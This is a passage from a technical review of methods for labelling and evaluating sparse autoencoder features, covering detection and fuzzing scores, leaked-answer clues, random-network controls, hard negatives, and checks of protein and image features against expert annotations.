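Output-based labels also helped Gur-Arieh and colleagues activate features that had seemed dead. Prompts built from these labels and from the promoted and suppressed tokens activated 62% of a sample of such features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from MLP layers. So a feature that never fires on one body of text may fire on another. But a two-token prompt was enough to activate most of the revived features, and one of the two tokens was the marker that opens every text. Such a prompt is so unlike ordinary writing that a feature's response to it is little evidence of what the feature normally does. Output-based labels are also limited to what the model's vocabulary can express. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, may not promote any words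 that reveal this.

### Models trained to name features

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to produce a label from the feature's direction alone. They give the model a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:" and add the direction to its activations at an intermediate layer. For each token $s$ in a short span at the end of the prompt,

$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \hat{\mathbf{v}}_f.$$

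Here $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the original list of activations, $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_f$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations in the span, and $\alpha$ is a strength, usually 0.2. The later layers learn to complete the prompt with the feature's label. (Natural language autoencoders also put internal states into words, but they describe a whole list of activations instead of one feature.)

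After training on 48,000 labelled features, the best model produced labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of unseen features that met the same quality standard as the training data. Without training, agreement was under 2%. A label counted as agreeing even if it was broader or narrower than the original, so the test was generous. Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The training labels come from top-activating examples, so the model can reproduce mistakes in those labels.

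Those mistakes are common. Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from one SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. The sample came from a single layer, and the team used its own judgment of what counts as coherent. Even so, the figure was low enough that they filtered the training labels.

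In some hand-picked cases, the trained model's label fits the examples better than the original. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest token is consistently "forever", and the trained model labels it "forever". Another is labelled "describing bad or unpleasant things", though its strongest token is always "nasty". *SAEExplainer* (2026), which uses a similar method, reports that a feature Neuronpedia labels "third-person singular verbs" fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, and that texts written to fit Neuronpedia's label did not activate it. In each case, the original label names a category that the word belongs to instead of the word itself. The same could be true of feature 9744's label, if the feature responds only to the word "stereotype".

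### One neuron, several labels

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the strongest examples were about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were sentences about past events that began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. A labeller who saw only one of these sets would have found an obvious label. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

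Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that the four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore tend to be neighbours with a common theme, whether or not the direction represents that theme. This would explain why annotators found patterns for random directions about as often as for neurons (82% and 80%). Image networks may be different. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the units of one layer, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The networks and tests are too different to compare these results directly. But if random directions get equally convincing labels, a label is poor evidence about a feature.

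The strongest examples weren't typical of the dataset. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Leaving out these outliers did not get rid of the illusion. However, the researchers found a few directions along which the same words became steadily more or less common in all four datasets. The study used one list of activations per sentence and no SAE, so its figures don't carry over to SAE features.

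Some of the patterns came from the annotators. When shown ten random sentences, both annotators found a pattern 14% of the time, and only one did in another 38% of cases. The most cautious annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction, and the least cautious found 1.6. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that labels written by language models change with the prompt and the choice of model, and are often too broad.

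### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's results from *Scaling Monosemanticity* on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels that o4-mini had written from activating texts. They picked features by hand, so their results don't give an error rate. They reasoned that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to use the method for safety.

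The researchers confirmed the basic results. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It fired more strongly the closer a sentence was to the topic. The researchers also steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's output to the model's activations. When they multiplied the output by 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

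Another feature, in layer 29, is labelled "references to coffee". It fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they steered the feature with a coefficient of −20, it wrote "casket". The word changed but the meaning stayed the same, which is good evidence that the feature is about the letters. The labeller probably made this mistake because "coff" begins "coffee" much more often than "coffin" in ordinary text, so most of the examples would have been about coffee. A layer-1 feature in the same collection is labelled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so the automatic method can capture the overlap when the examples show it.

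Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled "Morocco" also fired on "morsel" and "morals", and steering with it made the model write about mornings. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired just as readily on a photographer's exposure settings. A feature labelled as climate change was active on nearly 97% of all tokens.

Some of the steering results are harder to interpret. Steering with a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1 changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at 2. Steering with a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed its example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. Each output is a single continuation of 70 tokens from a fixed random seed, so the switch to soccer could easily be chance. The robin is harder to dismiss as chance because it appeared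 at all three strengths tested.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels can tell similar features apart. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. The researchers wrote ten terms to suit each label and measured how strongly all five features responded. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five sets. Some terms were rather contrived ("caffeine capitalism"), so the features may differ in ways that the test missed. But someone trying to steer the model towards café culture could not rely on the labels to choose the right feature.

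## Testing a label on new inputs

A label written from examples predicts how the feature will respond to texts that the labeller never saw. If the label "coffee" is right, the feature should fire on a new sentence about espresso and not on one about coffins. Researchers mostly score such predictions in one of three ways, called simulation, detection and fuzzing. A language model is the judge in all three, because an SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to check.

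### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest of the three and comes from the OpenAI project that had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2. A language model receives the label and some texts and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. (In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, it answers on a scale of 1 to 10.) Let $a_{st}$ be the true activation on token $t$ of text $s$, and $\hat{a}_{st}$ the prediction. The score is the correlation between the two over all the tokens of all the texts, pooled together:

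$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat{a}_{st}-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

The bars mark averages over all tokens. Perfect predictions score 1 and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0. The score depends only on the pattern of predictions, so a model that predicts every activation at half its true strength still scores 1.

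Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced detection and fuzzing as alternatives that need less compute. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all tokens, so they thought a label should mainly distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. In detection, a language model receives the label and a whole text, and predicts whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the model classifies the marked tokens as fitting the label or not. In texts that activate the feature, they mark tokens where it fires.

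Balanced accuracy is one way to score the yes-or-no answers:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr\nolimits_{+}[\text{yes}] + \Pr\nolimits_{-}[\text{no}]\right)$$

The first term is the share of positives that get a "yes", and the second is the share of negatives that get a "no". A model that always outputs "yes" scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Other studies report the AUC, the chance that the model rates a random positive above a random negative. Guessing also gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1.

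Detection and fuzzing can give the same label different scores. For example, a feature might fire on the word "the" only in legal documents but be labeled "the word 'the'". The label scores high on fuzzing because the marked tokens in the positive texts are all "the". It scores low on detection because almost every negative text also contains "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason.

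Scoring 100,000 features with an open Llama model costs an estimated $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. People also rated how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This agreement is reassuring about the model judges, but rating how well a label fits a passage doesn't show whether the label also fits many passages on which the feature is inactive.

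### Poodles and other dogs

Suppose a feature fires only on mentions of poodles, and the labeller writes "dogs". All the positive texts in a detection test are about poodles, and the model correctly classifies them as positive. If the negatives are random passages with no dogs in them, the model classifies those correctly too, and the label scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1) = 1.0$. If the negatives are about terriers and beagles, the model wrongly classifies them all as positive, and the label scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0) = 0.5$, which is no better than guessing.

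If a share $h$ of the negatives mention other dogs, the expected score is $1 - h/2$. When one random passage in a thousand mentions them, the expected score is 0.9995. A test on random text will therefore almost never show that "dogs" is too broad, and the label "animals" would score about as well.

The opposite mistake is to choose a label that is too narrow, such as "poodles" for a feature that fires on all dogs but most strongly on poodles. Inputs that don't activate the feature can't reveal this mistake, so the test has to include inputs that activate it weakly. Paulo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared ways of choosing examples for the labeller. Labels written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive texts, but they missed more of the texts that activated the feature weakly. Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation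 strengths could be too broad.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues work out how easily OpenAI's original score could miss an error. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The score used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random, so the error could show up only if one of the five random texts contained "2001". If $n$% of texts contain it, the chance of this is

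$$1 - (1 - n\%)^5 \approx 5n\%,$$

or about 0.5% when one text in a thousand mentions that year.

Huang and colleagues then ran a harder test on 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them in sentences. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether those tokens fitted the label. Only 64% of the fitting words and phrases activated the neuron (the label's precision), and 50% of the activating tokens fitted the label (its recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

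These labels did far better than labels paired with neurons at random, which scored zero on a combined measure of precision and recall. But the original scores didn't predict which labels would do well, with a correlation of −0.1 between the two tests. The sample included only high-scoring labels, which would weaken any correlation, so the original score might still be useful across its full range.

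The same researchers tested whether the labels identified neurons that the network uses. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced some neurons' activations with the ones they had when the prompt said 2000 instead, and checked whether the answer became 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the weak result was partly due to the labels.

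### High scores without the label

A language model can answer these tests correctly without using the label if the way researchers build the test texts reveals the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues in public data, starting with the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In the positive texts, Neuronpedia's software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 0.3 times the text's maximum. In the negatives, it marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens in the positives have any activation. Negatives therefore usually have more marks than positives, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9 for features of GPT-2 Small.

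Someone who knows this can pass the test by counting the marks. Chen's rule is to answer "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the fixed number for negatives, without using the label or the words of the text. Over 500 features, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored. The rule has an advantage because it is given the fixed number, but a version that inferred the number from the unlabelled marks still scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. That version's result was inconclusive on a much smaller set of tests for Gemma 2 2B.

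The language models may not have been counting marks. Chen rebuilt the tests so that positives and negatives had the same pattern of marks, which reduced the counting rule's score to 0.499. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the stored judges, changed by only 0.001, so that model was probably not relying on the number of marks. A score of 0.838 could still have come from something other than the label, and the original test could not show whether it did.

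OpenAI's simulation data has a different problem. Each neuron's set mixes texts that strongly activate it with random texts. A predictor that knows the average activation of each text, and nothing about individual tokens, gets a mean correlation of 0.288 on 400 of these neurons, well above the 0.160 of GPT-4's simulations. Chen separates the two kinds of success with the identity

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-q)(1-\hat{q})} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{q\,\hat{q}}.$$

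Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The quantity $q$ is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat{q}$ is the same share for the predictions. A label deserves some credit for correctly describing which texts activate a feature, but a single pooled score doesn't show whether the label also describes the right tokens.

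To remove clues about position, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text at random offsets, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text, then used labels to predict the activations of 49 features. The mean correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels from other features. An open model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern with a smaller gap (0.194 and 0.019). This is good evidence that the labels carry information about when the features fire. But labels from other features are a weak baseline, since even an overly broad label like "dogs" would predict the poodle feature's activations much better than "tax law" would.

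Researchers often use these scores to rank features or SAEs, and a misleading score could still give the right ranking if it inflated every result equally. Jev ranked the 49 features fairly similarly on Neuronpedia's texts and on the natural ones (a rank correlation of 0.732), and a test planned in advance did not show that the clues had changed the order. But that test wasn't very sensitive. When Chen deliberately added a position clue for half of a set of features, the test detected no effect in any of 200 trials. Published rankings may be sound, but this result is only weak evidence for them. The labelling and scoring procedure is another concern, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that choices in that procedure account for most of the variation in scores.

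### Random networks and random features

Labels can score about as well for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced their weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the fuzzing scores were close to those for the trained network. In a control, they replaced the input for each token with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

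Even with random weights, a network treats the same word in the same way each time, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday". The label "the word 'Tuesday'" then correctly describes the feature's activations and predicts them very well, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they tracked something more abstract than a word. In the random networks, features in later layers still tended to respond to only one token or a few. The researchers claim only that a high average score can't show that SAEs have found something learned, not that SAEs find nothing in trained networks.

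In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the features' decoder directions at random values. In another, training could move each direction only slightly from its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In a third, they froze the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. The randomised SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

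"Random" is a little misleading for the first two versions, because their encoders still trained normally. What activated each feature was therefore partly learned, and that is what a label describes. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also reflect a good deal of training. The frozen encoder is a more demanding comparison, similar to the test in which annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions as readily as in its neurons.

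Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check what SAEs recover. When some features were much more common than others, as happens in real text, four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all common, and the fourth recovered 43%. A researcher working on a real network has no list of true features, so they would have seen the 71% but not the share of features recovered.

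*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench, the usual set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of the tests, which measure the effects of removing features, sometimes gave worse scores the longer an SAE trained, and Chanin advises against using them. The test of automatic labels was at least repeatable. Five runs on one SAE with different random seeds averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a gap of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be chance. By that standard, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small.

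Labelling scores can be repeatable and still distinguish similar SAEs poorly. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and could not separate the variants' differences in labelling score from retraining noise. Chanin also could not check the labelling test against known features, because those features were artificial and had no text to describe.

### One label, many features

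A label can predict its feature's activations well without identifying the feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 hand-labelled SAE features from two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, at 18 places in the two networks. Picking out one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

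A shared label can be accurate, since two features in different layers may both respond to plural nouns. But the annotators noted that one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra, another in scientific contexts and another in several languages. The labels omit these differences, and a detection test with random negatives would rarely expose them. Similarly, in the comparison of coffee features in Llama 3.1 8B, only two of five labels picked out the right feature.

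McCann proposes testing a label against the feature's closest neighbours. Let $g_1, \dots, g_k$ be the $k$ features that fire on the most similar sets of texts to feature $f$. For each neighbour $g_i$, take a text $t^+$ that activates $f$ but not $g_i$, and a text $t^-$ that activates $g_i$ but not $f$. A language model uses the label $E$ to give each text a rating $J$ of how likely it is to activate the feature. The discrimination score is how often it ranks the pair correctly:

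$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Pr\left[J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\right]$$

If the poodle feature has a neighbour for terriers, the label "dogs" will score about 0.5 on that pair of features. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet run it.

McCann's less demanding proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too harsh, because a feature that fires on all plural nouns and only those would have its perfect score for "plural nouns" cut to about 0.01. The 82.1% figure may not apply to other collections. This one has many features for closely related points of grammar, and its labels average three words. McCann expects more sharing among automatic labels, but those are usually longer, so exact duplicates may well be rarer even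 if many labels mean nearly the same thing.

### Looking for counterexamples

The poodle example suggests improving the test by choosing texts that could prove the label wrong, which researchers call hard negatives. Some describe something similar to the labelled concept but outside it, such as a sentence about wolves for the label "dogs". Others fit the label but fail to activate the feature, such as a sentence about terriers.

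Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. They found that existing methods tend to produce labels that are too broad, as we would expect if those methods were tested only on random text. They also improve labels step by step, exploring possible revisions as branches of a tree, and divide each label into components so that it can cover a feature with more than one meaning. In the poodle case, a sentence about terriers that didn't activate the feature would count against the label "dogs" and suggest "poodles" instead. The next round might test sentences about cockapoos or about a pub with "poodle" in its name.

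A related method inserts words suspected of activating a feature into text where the concept is absent. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) examines features that seem to represent reasoning because they are more active on step-by-step arguments than on ordinary text. When the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with a feature into text that contained no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features fired. Many of these features may be responding to expressions like "therefore" and "step by step". Such wording normally accompanies reasoning, and the paper argues that because an SAE is trained to keep few entries active, it can capture the simple verbal cue and lose the more varied parts of reasoning. The label "reasoning" would be much too strong for such a feature.

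*SAGE* (2025) uses a language model to run the whole process. The model proposes a description of the feature, writes texts to test it, measures the activations, and then accepts, rejects or refines the description. It can also produce several descriptions for one feature. Because the model writes its own texts, it is much easier to test ones that rarely occur in ordinary writing. However, the model may not think of the right text. If it has only seen examples about coffee, it may try "espresso", "tea" and "café" but never "coffin", even if the feature responds to that word too.

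### Agreement among labellers

*DECODE* adds human review and compares several models' answers. Three language models each write a label for every feature, and three different scores test each label. The idea of comparing models' answers comes from research in which several people code the same interviews and treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. An expert compares similar features to see whether they divide up a concept arbitrarily, judges whether the labels match the examples, and then decides where any failure came from. A label can miss a shared piece of spelling or a shared context, or the feature can be too incoherent to describe. For example, labeling the "coff" feature "references to coffee" would miss the shared spelling.

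No expert can review all 16,384 features in the case study by hand. The system recommends features for the expert to review, starting with representative ones and later moving to ones that are hard for its classifiers. The classifiers are trained on the expert's decisions and used to classify the remaining features, so most of the final judgments are extrapolated from a small number of human ones.

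Agreement between models is weaker evidence for a label than it looks, because the models learn from much the same text and are labelling the same feature. Suppose three models each mislabel one feature in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three will mislabel fewer than one feature in a hundred ($0.2^3 = 0.008$). But if one feature in ten has examples that mislead all three in the same way, all three will mislabel at least one in ten. They may well give those features the same wrong label, as three models shown only the coffee examples of "coff" probably would.

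Agreement can show that a label is repeatable, meaning that it doesn't depend on one model's quirks or a lucky choice of words, and that the examples have a pattern that readers of this kind reliably notice. But the feature may respond to something that usually comes with that pattern, and agreement can't rule this out. Disagreement is often more useful, since it suggests that the examples support more than one label or have no clear pattern.

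Models may agree because they share biases, so *DECODE* adds the three scores. But those scores also depend on language models, which can have the same biases. Human reviewers have different habits but can also be biased, like the annotators who found themes in random sentences. Bias can affect which texts the models try and whether they think a text fits the label, but not the measurement of whether the feature fired. If a feature labelled "coffee" fires strongly on "coffin", the label is inadequate even if every model agrees on it.

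### Grading the evidence

How much testing a label needs depends on what people use it to claim. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and graded the evidence for four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | selected examples that activate it | correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives | hard negatives, counterexamples, and tests against similar features |
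| The feature predicts or diagnoses something | a correlation in the training data | good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | tests of generalisation and calibration, with checks for confounding and leaked answers |
| The feature has a role in the network's mechanism | activity alongside other features, or changes in behaviour without proper controls | a targeted intervention with the predicted effect | controlled changes of meaning, allowance for reconstruction error, and tests of other possible pathways |
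| The feature is useful for controlling the model | a few selected successes | improvement over a baseline, with side effects checked | comparison with equally well-tuned methods, and tests of robustness and persistence |

On this scale, a label written from top examples and never tested has only weak support. A good detection score with random negatives raises the support to moderate, but the label can still be wrong, as "dogs" is for the poodle feature. The grades apply to each claim separately, so there can be excellent evidence about what activates a feature but weak evidence about what the network does with it.

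Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a good test has to hold constant whatever should make no difference according to the label. If the label names a grammatical pattern, the feature should keep firing when the researcher swaps in other words that fit the pattern, but if it names a word, swapping that word should turn the feature off. A researcher therefore has to decide what a vague label like "coffee" means before choosing hard negatives for it.

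The researcher also has to know what the lookalikes are. Most people can name other dogs to test the label "poodle", but writing hard negatives for "zinc-binding site" requires knowing which other metals bind to proteins in similar places, and which sites look as if they should bind zinc but don't.

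## Checking features against expert annotations

Biologists have already recorded much of what a researcher needs to test the label "zinc-binding site". Swiss-Prot, the part of a large protein database that curators have reviewed, marks binding sites, domains and other regions along each protein. A researcher can run these proteins through a network and compare the positions where a feature fires with the positions the curators marked, without needing a language model to judge whether the label fits. The database also marks sites that bind other metals, which provide many hard negatives.

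### Precision, recall and F1

The researcher sets a threshold above which the feature counts as firing. Let $TP$ be the number of marked positions where it fires, $FP$ the number of unmarked positions where it fires, and $FN$ the number of marked positions where it doesn't. Then

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the feature's firings that land on marked positions. Recall, $R$, is the share of marked positions where it fires. (When Jing Huang and colleagues tested labels for GPT-2 neurons, they treated the label as the predictor and the neuron as the standard, so the two terms had opposite roles there.)

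If a feature fires on 80 of 100 annotated zinc-binding sites and on 20 other sites, its precision and recall are both 0.8, so its F1 is also 0.8. The overlap score that Bau and colleagues used for image units divides the 80 hits by the 120 sites that are annotated or activate the feature, which gives 0.67.

Now suppose the feature really responds to two cysteines (a kind of amino acid that often holds zinc) a certain distance apart. If 80 of the zinc sites have this pattern, and so do 20 sites without zinc, the feature also gets an F1 of 0.8. The score depends on how many errors there are, but what the errors have in common matters more here. A biologist who found the cysteine pattern in all 20 extra sites would have good reason to change the label.

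Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) found a real example of this problem in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. They compared SAE features with experimentally verified regions for 270 motifs, which are short functional patterns in proteins. Feature f27416 identified the positions of 17 motifs with an AUC above 0.9. A researcher who checked it against only one of them would probably have named it after that motif. But all 17 lie at the same end of the protein chain, the C-terminus, and the feature had no predictive power for motifs elsewhere.

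The label "end of the protein" would be too broad, though, because the feature fired in 96% of proteins with a known C-terminal motif but only 39% of randomly chosen proteins. It may track something that C-terminal motifs share. Some of the 39% may contain motifs that nobody has recorded, so we can't tell from these figures how many of those firings are mistakes.

### What counts as finding a domain

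Annotations and features often differ in size. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, an 8-million-parameter language model that learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of a protein. They checked the features against 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. One feature, f/7653, fires on two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else in the test proteins. Its precision is perfect, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall is 0.011 and its F1 would be about 0.02.

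That seems unfair to a feature that finds every domain, so Simon and Zou changed the definition of recall. They count a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it:

$$R_{\text{domain}} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one hit}}{\text{all domains}}$$

Precision still counts individual amino acids. Under this rule, the recombinase feature's recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

The change makes sense for finding features that are related to a concept, but a perfect score is now weaker evidence of what the feature represents. A feature that fires on the whole domain and one that fires on a single position in it can both score 1.0 and get the same label. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) describe four features from the same model that share the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" but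 fire on different parts of the domain. One fires on the links between two regions rich in helices, for instance, and another on the middle of one such region.

Experts' labels can also be too narrow. Simon and Zou found three features that matched the barrel-shaped part of a family of proteins called TonB-dependent receptors. One was specific to these barrels (F1 of 0.998). The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to barrels in other proteins. Their lower precision shows that the label is too narrow for them, because Swiss-Prot contains many other barrels, which act as hard negatives.

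### Choosing the best of thousands

Simon and Zou found 2,548 SAE features in their best layer that matched some concept with an F1 above 0.5. Individual neurons had at most 46 such matches in a layer. The SAE features covered up to 143 different concepts, while the neurons covered up to 15.

The first comparison is less dramatic than it looks, because each layer has 320 neurons and 10,240 SAE features. The best layers had matches for about 14% of neurons and 25% of features. The threshold is also fairly low, since a feature with an F1 just above 0.5 could have half of its firings outside the concept.

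A large dictionary also improves the best match by luck. With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and the five activation thresholds that Simon and Zou tried, there are about 22 million possible scores per layer. Suppose an unrelated feature has a one in a thousand chance of matching some rare concept well. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{10240} \approx 0.99996.$$

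To guard against coincidental matches, Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins in half. They chose matches on one half and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 on the other, where a coincidental match would usually fail. They also repeated the analysis on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. They found no features that matched biological concepts in Swiss-Prot, although hundreds matched individual amino acids.

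Random networks did much worse here than in Heap and colleagues' tests of automatic labels, probably because recognising a binding site requires more than treating each amino acid consistently. The control also partly addresses the worry about dictionary size, since the SAEs for the shuffled network were just as large.

Held-out proteins can't correct for a misleading correlation that holds throughout the database. If the cysteine pattern accompanies zinc in 80 out of 100 sites in both halves, the feature will score 0.8 in both. A random split can also put closely related proteins in both halves, which makes the second half a less independent test than it seems. Setlur and colleagues reduced this problem in their data by grouping similar sequences and sampling at most one protein from each group.

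Setlur and colleagues tested whether the local shape of a protein predicts where a feature fires. They shuffled the firing positions within each protein 100 times to see how well the prediction would do by chance. They also corrected for the number of features, aiming to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features that pass. In layer 4, nearly 93% of features passed.

But passing this test means only that the association is better than chance, which is a very low standard here. A typical feature fires on about 1% of positions, so a random classifier would score about 0.01 out of 1 on the measure used, the area under the precision-recall curve. Of the layer 4 features significantly linked to shape, 82% scored below 0.3 on new proteins and only 6% scored above 0.6. We could reasonably say that most of these features are related to shape, but not that shape tells us what they mean. Most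 of the shapes were also AlphaFold's predictions, which the researchers acknowledge could make the argument circular.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Researchers can go beyond the correlations in an image dataset by changing the images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) started with CUB, a dataset of bird photographs annotated for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern. They trained SAEs on the activations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched features to attributes by F1 score.

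One attribute may correspond to several features. "Striped belly", for example, might depend on one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore also built small groups of features. Their method picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the pictures it already covers, and then looks for a feature that matches the rest. It counts the group as active if any member fires, and stops when another feature no longer improves F1. Groups of up to three matched the annotations better than single features did. (A rule that counts any member as enough suits an attribute with several varieties better than it suits stripes and bellies, where both features should have to fire.)

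The researchers then used an image editor to make synCUB, a set of 2,933 pairs of bird pictures that are meant to differ in one attribute. A bird's breast might change from solid to spotted, for example, while its pose and background stay the same. A second set, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs in which the editor removed one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from an everyday scene. A feature that tracks spotted breasts should switch on when the spots appear, while one that tracks a kind of bird or background that usually goes with spots should not change.

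Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the share of pairs in which the features matched to the new attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Let $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ be the same quantity for the attribute that the edit removed. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

If the first group switches on in 60% of pairs and never off, and the second switches off in 50% and never on, the score is $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$. For synCOCO, which only removes objects, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to zero. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on both sets.

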